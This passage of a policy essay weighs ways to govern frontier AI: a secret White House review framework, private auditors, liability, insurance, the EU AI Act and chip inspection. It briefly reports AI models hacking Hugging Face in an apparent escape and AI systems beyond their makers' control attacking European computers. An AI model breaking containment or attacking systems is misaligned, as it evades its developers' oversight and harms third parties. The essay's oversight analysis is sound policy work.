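The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies but did not plan to publish it.

The public knows about the framework from people who attended or heard about those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from various parts of the government would share the review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and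 limits on employee access.

The limits on employees address a real danger, since a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside sees it. But they could be expensive for a lab that relies on its newest model to write code, because it would have to go back to an older one during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets testers examine something close to the final product, but makes delay more likely because the review cannot overlap with much of the development.

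The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this spares their makers from the review but also exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because those look "government-approved". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

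### Is a voluntary review really a licence?

No law requires frontier developers to get a licence, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a statute to support it.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has licensing in practice, because the government's steps together amounted to it even though no single step did. The government showed with Anthropic that it could remove a model, and OpenAI then waited for approval before releasing its own. An official's statement to Axios supports this argument. The official said that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough.

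Critics on the right make the same charge. Thierer of R Street called the system "de facto licensing" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. A formal licence at least comes with a published standard and usually a way to appeal, but a company that needs officials' informal approval has neither.

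The argument applies only to perhaps three or four companies with the most capable closed models, and everyone else can still release what they like. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it would have risked officials using export controls again, and a company with customers around the world would be reckless to take that risk. For the leading labs, "licensing" fairly describes how the system worked that summer, even though it has no basis in statute.

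### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It says it wants only the rules of procedure, the terms of participation, the names of those involved and the government's legal authority, not the classified tests.

The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI labs about which trusted partners could get early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as the record of its legal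 authority.

Officials' reasons included that releasing the information could cause "grave damage to national security", and that they had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the August comments of a White House official, who treated the framework as unclassified but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

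Secrecy also affects competition. Companies that officials did not brief may decline to join because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that attended the meetings can design their next model with the review in mind. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that groups on both the left and the right want the text published.

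### The risk of favouritism

A secret rule makes it hard to tell whether officials are treating companies equally, and this administration had already clashed with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and control of autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. On 28 August a federal judge found the government's actions in that dispute "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

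That ruling makes it more plausible that officials acted out of hostility in June, but does not prove it. Amazon's warning was real, and the administration later restricted OpenAI too, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that in the next case a president could hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's, and no outsider could compare the two decisions.

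### The defence of flexible, unpublished rules

The White House has said little in public to defend the secrecy. It argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. A stronger defence is that developers could train models to pass published tests without making the models safer, and foreign agencies could learn from the tests which attacks the United States fears most. Spies would also learn from a published list of trusted partners where they could try to steal an unreleased model.

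Flexible rules can keep up with a model's hacking ability, which can change a great deal in a few months. Officials can adjust a private agreement in an afternoon. If they had written a precise public definition of a dangerous model in June, it might have been out of date by September. A voluntary arrangement also lets the government learn what works before Congress puts rules into law.

These are good reasons to hide the tests and perhaps the partners' names, but much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, how long it can take or how a company can object. Officials could also stay flexible without secrecy by publishing the framework, revising it as often as they liked and dating each version.

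Openness can also make models safer. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page technical report, and outside researchers published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that the people working to prevent another such escape cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it.

The government could black out the sensitive passages in the seven pages and publish the rest, much as California lets developers do with their safety frameworks. It told Protect Democracy that no part of the records was safe to release on its own. A judge can test that claim by reading the framework in private.

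## The case for private auditors, liability and insurance

People who distrust both the White House and the labs want someone else to judge whether a frontier model is safe. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Courts and insurers could also influence developers by making them pay for the harm their models cause.

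### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known plan for private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that officials struggle to turn a goal such as "few accidents" into technical requirements, and that the technology changes before they finish. Governments therefore leave much of the detail to industry standards bodies. Nobody elected those bodies, yet their technical standards often decide how much danger the public must accept in return for a useful product.

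Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to secure it. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might inspect every software update, while another might monitor data from cars on the road. The government would check the accident figures and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often.

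An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), stresses that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals. All must meet the government's target, so a regulator would win clients by meeting it more cheaply or with less disruption. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce new tools that a government would be unlikely to build, such as AI systems that continually sample a bank's transactions.

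The plan works only if the government can measure the outcome. Car crashes are common enough to count, but the catastrophes that frontier rules target are so rare that a private regulator could do poor work for years and still have a perfect record. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case.

### From licence to emergency referral

The FRONTIER Act would apply much of this plan to frontier AI through its independent verification organizations (IVOs). King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing these bodies over writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practice will change. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, likes combining one public standard with competing verifiers that can keep improving their methods.

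The bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The very largest would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. If a company promised to run a biological weapons test that was far too easy, it would pass the yearly audit by running the test, and the IVO would have to point out that the test was useless.

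Under the July text from the U.S. House, an applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan adequate.

The IVO would then report at least every six months, and its assessment would include models that only the company's own staff use. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold it back. If a report arrived on 1 June, the company would have until 15 June to explain what it will do about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that is enough. By 1 July the company would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted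 copy of the report. The bill's section on IVOs requires the company to answer each recommendation but not to adopt any.

An IVO that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide whether to issue an emergency order. Three days is a long time if the danger is imminent, and the 72 hours start only when the IVO reaches its conclusion. An IVO worried about losing a client could delay that conclusion.

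The bill does give an IVO a reason to point out problems. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. It would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

If the bill became law in March 2027, the first report might not arrive until 2029. The licensing rules would be due in September 2027, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

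### What the states have tried

Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, are the closest state parallel to the federal plan, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has only told state officials to study whether an IVO system would work and what effects it would have.

Under a Connecticut pilot scheme, the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court but not protect it completely (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). A failed California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. A shield like that gives a company a reason to do whatever earns the certificate and little reason to do more. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that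 a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January.

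### The easiest auditor

A developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one, so auditors that want more clients have a reason to go easy on their existing ones. Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that lost their reputations in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities shopped around for favourable ratings, which put pressure on competing agencies to be generous.

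The danger is greatest when anyone can become an auditor. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lenient auditor's licence. But officials can spot leniency only if they can check difficult technical judgements themselves. Weil argues that a government with that much expertise would have little need for private verifiers. He overstates the point, since checking a sample of an auditor's work takes fewer experts than doing all the work. Even so, checking a sample would take more experts than CAISI has now.

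### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors made up the numbers.

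In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

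Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The new system cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the plants with the highest readings.

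The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, surprise checks and better pay on the improvement. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no checks, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if assignment weren't random.

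The FRONTIER Act's main protections against lenient IVOs are certification and the threat of losing it. Gujarat's old system had both, and they did not work, partly because the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. The federal bill has some better protections. It would stop developers from tying a yearly auditor's pay to the result, and it would require rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to test an IVO's findings, much like the surprise visits in Gujarat. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. But developers would still choose and pay their IVOs.

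### Assigning auditors to AI labs

The Under Secretary could instead assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a similar system, in which a central body would accredit and fund evaluators. According to the paper, AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. Central funding would help, but a developer could still avoid the strictest evaluators unless the clearinghouse also made the assignments.

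Assigning auditors at random may matter even more for AI than it did in Gujarat. Hundreds of plants there needed audits, so an honest auditor who lost one client could look for another. With only about five frontier labs, an IVO that upset one of them could lose a fifth of its possible market. But a lottery among two or three qualified IVOs would achieve less than one among the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the first year of the experiment.

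AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer can go back to a factory and measure the sulphur dioxide again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a lab could control a model that was trying to deceive it. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and a third might not be able to tell who was right. Surprise checks would therefore work best on simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran.

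If the government assigns auditors, an administration could also exclude those it dislikes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Critics may fear that such evaluators will be too strict, just as others fear that former lab employees will be too lenient, and an administration could use either worry to justify an exclusion. Drawing auditors at random from a published list would limit officials' influence, though they would still decide who was on the list.

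There may not be enough good auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in their number, credible oversight of them and clear liability rules. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show what conclusions an audit can and cannot support. The scale would make it harder for a company to present a quick review of its documents as a thorough investigation. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

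Trahan's office called IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the June draft. An IVO can change its tests without a public consultation, but it is still limited to tests that have been developed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Government testers have the same problem, so it is a reason to spend more on testing research regardless of who does the audits.

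### When lawsuits deter

Under liability, nobody has to approve a model in advance, but people it harms can sue. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and asked when each would lead a company to take enough care.

Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than officials do. A developer that expects to pay for any harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, including ways that no regulator has thought of. Frontier developers know their models best, so on this point Shavell's comparison favours liability. Liability also saves the cost of constant supervision, because courts act only after something has gone wrong. This saving matters less for frontier AI because there are few labs to supervise.

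Regulation works better than liability when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Suppose a terrorist uses several AI models to design a pathogen. The victims' families would have to find out which models helped and show that the advice went beyond what a library could offer. In an ordinary negligence case, they would also have to prove that the developer was careless. If the terrorist ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. A legal duty of care, like the one in the Senate negotiations, would clarify what the developer owed the public, but the families would still lack that evidence.

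Regulation also works better than liability when the company could not pay for the harm, and this inability to pay is the main problem with relying on liability for catastrophic AI risks.

As an invented example, suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $5 billion in damage a year (0.5% of $1 trillion), so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose no more than its $50 billion. The safeguard would therefore save it an average of only $250 million a year (0.5% of $50 billion), and a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

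A company could pay less than its stock market value suggests, because its shares would collapse after a catastrophe. Executives also care about their reputations and about not killing people. But liability alone would give this developer only a twentieth of the financial incentive it needs.

Shavell thought that liability and regulation often work best together, and the federal bill would allow for both. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it preserves laws that apply generally, which should leave ordinary negligence claims available. But an IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed while licensed, unless its wilful misconduct resulted in death or serious injury. Even then, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence.

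Without some protection from liability, few firms would become IVOs, since a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But with full immunity, a careless IVO would risk losing little except its licence. Congress could cap an IVO's liability at a few years' fees. This would compensate very few victims of a disaster, but it would give the IVO a financial reason to be careful.

### How insurers could price the risk

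Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. The government would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum level of liability insurance and make sure the insurer could pay claims. The insurer would then assess the developer, set a premium and make cover conditional on safety measures. Unlike an auditor, which would keep its fee, an insurer would have to pay claims if it judged a developer too leniently.

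An earlier example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 as a laboratory backed by fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a faulty toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it. But a rogue AI system could attack a company that had never bought the model, so customers would put less pressure on the developer to make it safe.

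In the simplest case, an insurer sets a premium by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size, then adding something for its costs and profit. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million data breach, the average loss is $10 million a year. If a stronger defence cuts the chance to 1%, the developer could save about $5 million a year on its premium.

Weil suggests that insurers could look at a model's training computation, its safety tests and how widely people use it. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, which would reward companies for being open. Policies would last a year, and insurers would reassess a developer after any major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights.

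Some insurers already cover AI risks. Weil reports that the German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, support policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber policies now cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These products and exclusions mostly concern ordinary business losses, and none of the cover Weil lists is close to large enough to pay for a catastrophe.

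### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Car insurers can estimate risk from thousands of past claims, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and a small disagreement about the odds makes a huge difference to the price. On $100 billion of cover, the basic premium would be $1 billion a year if the yearly chance of a total loss were 1%, and $100 million if it were 0.1%.

A decade without a catastrophe would not show which insurance price was right. With five labs, the chance of such a decade would be about 60% if each lab's yearly risk were 1% (0.99^50), and about 95% if it were 0.1%.

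Weil replies that insurers have priced new risks before. They covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and they pooled their money to insure nuclear reactors after Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. An insurer can set a price without knowing the exact probability of a loss, but only if it could survive that loss. An insurer with $20 billion in capital would go bankrupt whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $1 trillion, so, like the developer, it would have little reason to care about the difference.

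Insurers also depend on their clients' losses being mostly independent of one another. A fire in one factory rarely means fires in a thousand others, but a flaw in a widely used model could lead thousands of businesses to file claims in the same week.

Weil accepts that private insurance cannot cover the largest disasters. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and pay for false ones, and the government to oversee the risks that premiums do not reflect. He also argues that the precautions that prevent smaller losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, would prevent many of the largest ones. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face supports his argument, since it involved the kind of containment failure that could lead to something much worse. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model that gives dangerous advice about pathogens may cause no small claims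 before it contributes to a massive one, so an insurer would get no early warning.

### Compulsory cover and shared liability

The strongest reason to make catastrophe insurance compulsory is that developers are unlikely to buy it voluntarily, because it would cover damages they could otherwise avoid paying by going bankrupt.

Whether an insurance requirement would change a developer's behaviour depends on how much cover it requires. In the example of the developer with $50 billion, suppose the law required $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets. If the insurer priced the risk correctly, the $1 billion safeguard would save the developer $500 million in premiums and $250 million in expected losses of its own, which is less than the safeguard costs. With $250 billion of cover, the total saving would be $1.5 billion, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But $250 billion is two and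 a half times the annual limit on payouts under the US terrorism insurance programme, which relies partly on government money.

Developers could share the cost instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operators of every licensed nuclear reactor in the country can be charged for an accident at one of them. Five AI developers with $50 billion each could put up $250 billion. This would help victims, but the careless developer would still lose no more than $50 billion. Any extra pressure to be careful would have to come from its rivals, who would have good reason to watch it and complain. They might also resent paying for an accident they had no power to prevent.

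Compulsory insurance could also work like licensing, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate, even if insurers refused only because they did not understand its technology. Weil thinks a company that cannot afford its premium should slow down or change course. That makes sense if the premium reflects real danger, but a nervous insurer might charge a safe newcomer more than an established lab with a long record. Open-weight developers could struggle most, because an insurer cannot monitor copies of a model that the developer no longer controls.

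A developer could shop for a lenient insurer, just as it could for a lenient auditor, and choose one that charged little, asked few questions and lacked the capital to pay a large claim. Weil would therefore have the government enforce solvency rules. He would also make developers bear part of each loss, because a fully insured company has less reason to be careful. American regulators have long experience checking insurers' finances, which gives his plan an advantage over IVOs, whose work officials have never had to judge.

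### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages based on the disaster that nearly occurred.

In the same example, the developer could pay only $50 billion of the $1 trillion in damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $950 billion. Suppose its practices lead to 100 near misses for every catastrophe. A court could charge it $9.5 billion for each near miss ($950 billion divided by 100). Over time, the developer would face the full expected cost of its behaviour, and it could afford each award.

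The figure of 100 is hard to justify because nobody knows how many near misses come before an AI catastrophe. If the true number were 1,000, the right award would be $950 million, and a jury that guessed 100 would make the developer pay ten times too much.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If a near miss caused $20 million in damage, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $200 million. Even an alarming incident would usually give no one grounds to sue if it harmed nobody.

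Large damage awards could also discourage developers from disclosing near misses. Many near misses would become known only because the developer reported them, and a company that expected to pay billions in damages if it reported one would have a strong reason not to. Courts would need to treat developers that disclosed their own failures much more leniently than those that hid them.

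## The case for European and international rules

Auditors, insurers and courts all depend on national law, and a government can impose them only on developers within its reach. The harm from a frontier model may cross borders. A pathogen, for example, can travel by plane. *Open letter on AI safety to the European Council*, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warns that AI systems beyond their makers' control attacked European computer systems this year.

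When harm crosses borders, each government has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a safety rule would cost one country $10 billion and prevent $100 billion in expected harm worldwide. If that country would suffer 5% of the harm, the rule would save it only $5 billion, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would reject it. But if 20 such countries each adopted the rule, each would pay $10 billion and avoid $100 billion in expected harm, $5 billion from each country's adoption.

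A common rule would also ease the fear that caution only helps a rival. In his September essay, Amodei called for safety standards coordinated among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China, according to Garekar. In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House called for at least a minimum of global governance, including shared monitoring and emergency channels between governments.

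### What the EU AI Act asks of the largest models

The European Union already has common rules for its 27 members in the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose models themselves. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, give businesses that build on it the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork.

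Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

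The law does not specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Its safety chapter lists four dangers that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release.

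This resembles California's SB 53, but the code also expects outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office how it does so.

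According to the open letter, the scheme's main weakness is that its most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, for example on computing use and test results.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties directly. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the office could not punish them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million,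 hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since. As of early December, the Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer or removed a model.

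The office has a lot of power for its size. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Because there are only a handful of frontier labs, 36 people can read every safety report, but they could hardly repeat every developer's tests. The EU also depends on hearing about problems in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

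An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It also gave developers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable labels on AI-generated content. The duties on frontier models kept their original date, except that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

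### How far a large market's power reaches

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. The EU has about 450 million residents, a market too large for most global companies to give up. If making a separate European version of a product costs more than making every version to the European standard, a company will apply that standard everywhere, even if no other government requires it.

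Frontier models partly fit this description. Training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and a test for biological weapons risks done for the AI Office covers the same model that people use in the United States. The effect is weaker for features that a company can switch off by location. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold a new model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

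Europe has this power only over companies that need European customers. If Europe brings in 15% of a developer's profits and a rule would cut its worldwide profits by 20%, leaving Europe would cost less than complying. A lab could also keep its most dangerous model for its own staff and never sell it in Europe, which would leave the model largely outside the law. The AI Act also excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. Like California, the EU has little power over foreign developers that do no business within its borders, even if Europeans can download their models.

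People outside the EU have no vote in Brussels, so Americans can object to the Brussels effect on the same grounds that Ohioans can object to California's laws.

### Three designs for an international body

The least intrusive design is a shared scientific assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has summarised research for governments since 1988 without any power over emissions. The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work for AI, and the United Nations now has its own scientific panel, with Yoshua Bengio as co-chair. Countries that cannot test models themselves would get the same facts as those that can. But a panel that depends on published research will know little about models that labs keep private.

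Common testing standards would go further. If testers in London, Tokyo and Washington used the same methods, a developer could have a model tested once and all three governments could accept the result. Governments could also compare models directly, which they cannot do when each lab designs its own test.

Canada is promoting a Technology Stability Board for AI, which might do some of this work. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts by September. On 3 December he said that something needs to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. Finance ministries,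 central banks and regulators agree standards there and review one another's compliance, but the board cannot force a country to follow them. A similar board for AI could start without a treaty, but governments could easily leave or ignore it.

The most demanding design is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check its records against what they find. They also use seals, cameras and swabs that pick up traces of uranium. If material is missing, the country has to explain where it went.

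### What AI inspectors would inspect

An AI inspectorate would probably count advanced chips, much as nuclear inspectors count uranium. Chips are physical objects, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Software would be harder to track because inspectors cannot see it from outside a building.

Training a frontier model also takes a great many chips. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days it would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 32,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer.

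The researcher Yonadav Shavit worked out in 2023 how inspectors might use this fact. Chip makers would report who bought each chip, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said they were. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and code. An inspector could then pick two points in the record, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matched. A developer would find it hard to invent a record that passed this check.

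Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly used a share *s* of its registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked *n* chips would have a 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* chance of catching at least one. If the developer misused 32,000 of a million chips, *s* would be 3.2%, and inspectors who checked 100 would catch the developer about 96% of the time.

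Developers would worry about inspectors stealing their models, and governments would worry about spies. Inspectors could therefore repeat the training inside the developer's data centre and take away only a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that would change if the weights did. They would also need to test finished models and check their security, since a fully documented training run can still produce a dangerous model. Both sides would have to trust the machines that ran the checks, and engineers have not yet shown that such a system works between hostile countries.

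### How a country might cheat

Random checks only work on chips that inspectors know about. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and did some of the work at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that agreed to them.

Inspectors could look for hidden AI chips by comparing factory output with registered stocks, and for hidden data centres by using satellite images, electricity records and reports from whistleblowers. A large AI data centre is hard to conceal, but it can look like an ordinary data centre. A country that makes its own chips could also falsify its factories' output records.

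Cheating with declared chips may be even harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. Snapshots would help only if the chips recorded them accurately. A country could also divide a training run among many small sites or distil a foreign model, which takes less computation than training one from scratch.

Better training methods make inspection harder every year. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, the run that took 32,000 chips would need about 3,600, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone with its weights can copy them, which nobody can do with uranium. An inspectorate could therefore police a temporary limit on the largest training runs much better than a permanent ban on a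 particular ability.

Detected violations also need to have consequences. The IAEA can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so the real penalty for cheating would be that the other side stopped complying too.

### Where governments stand

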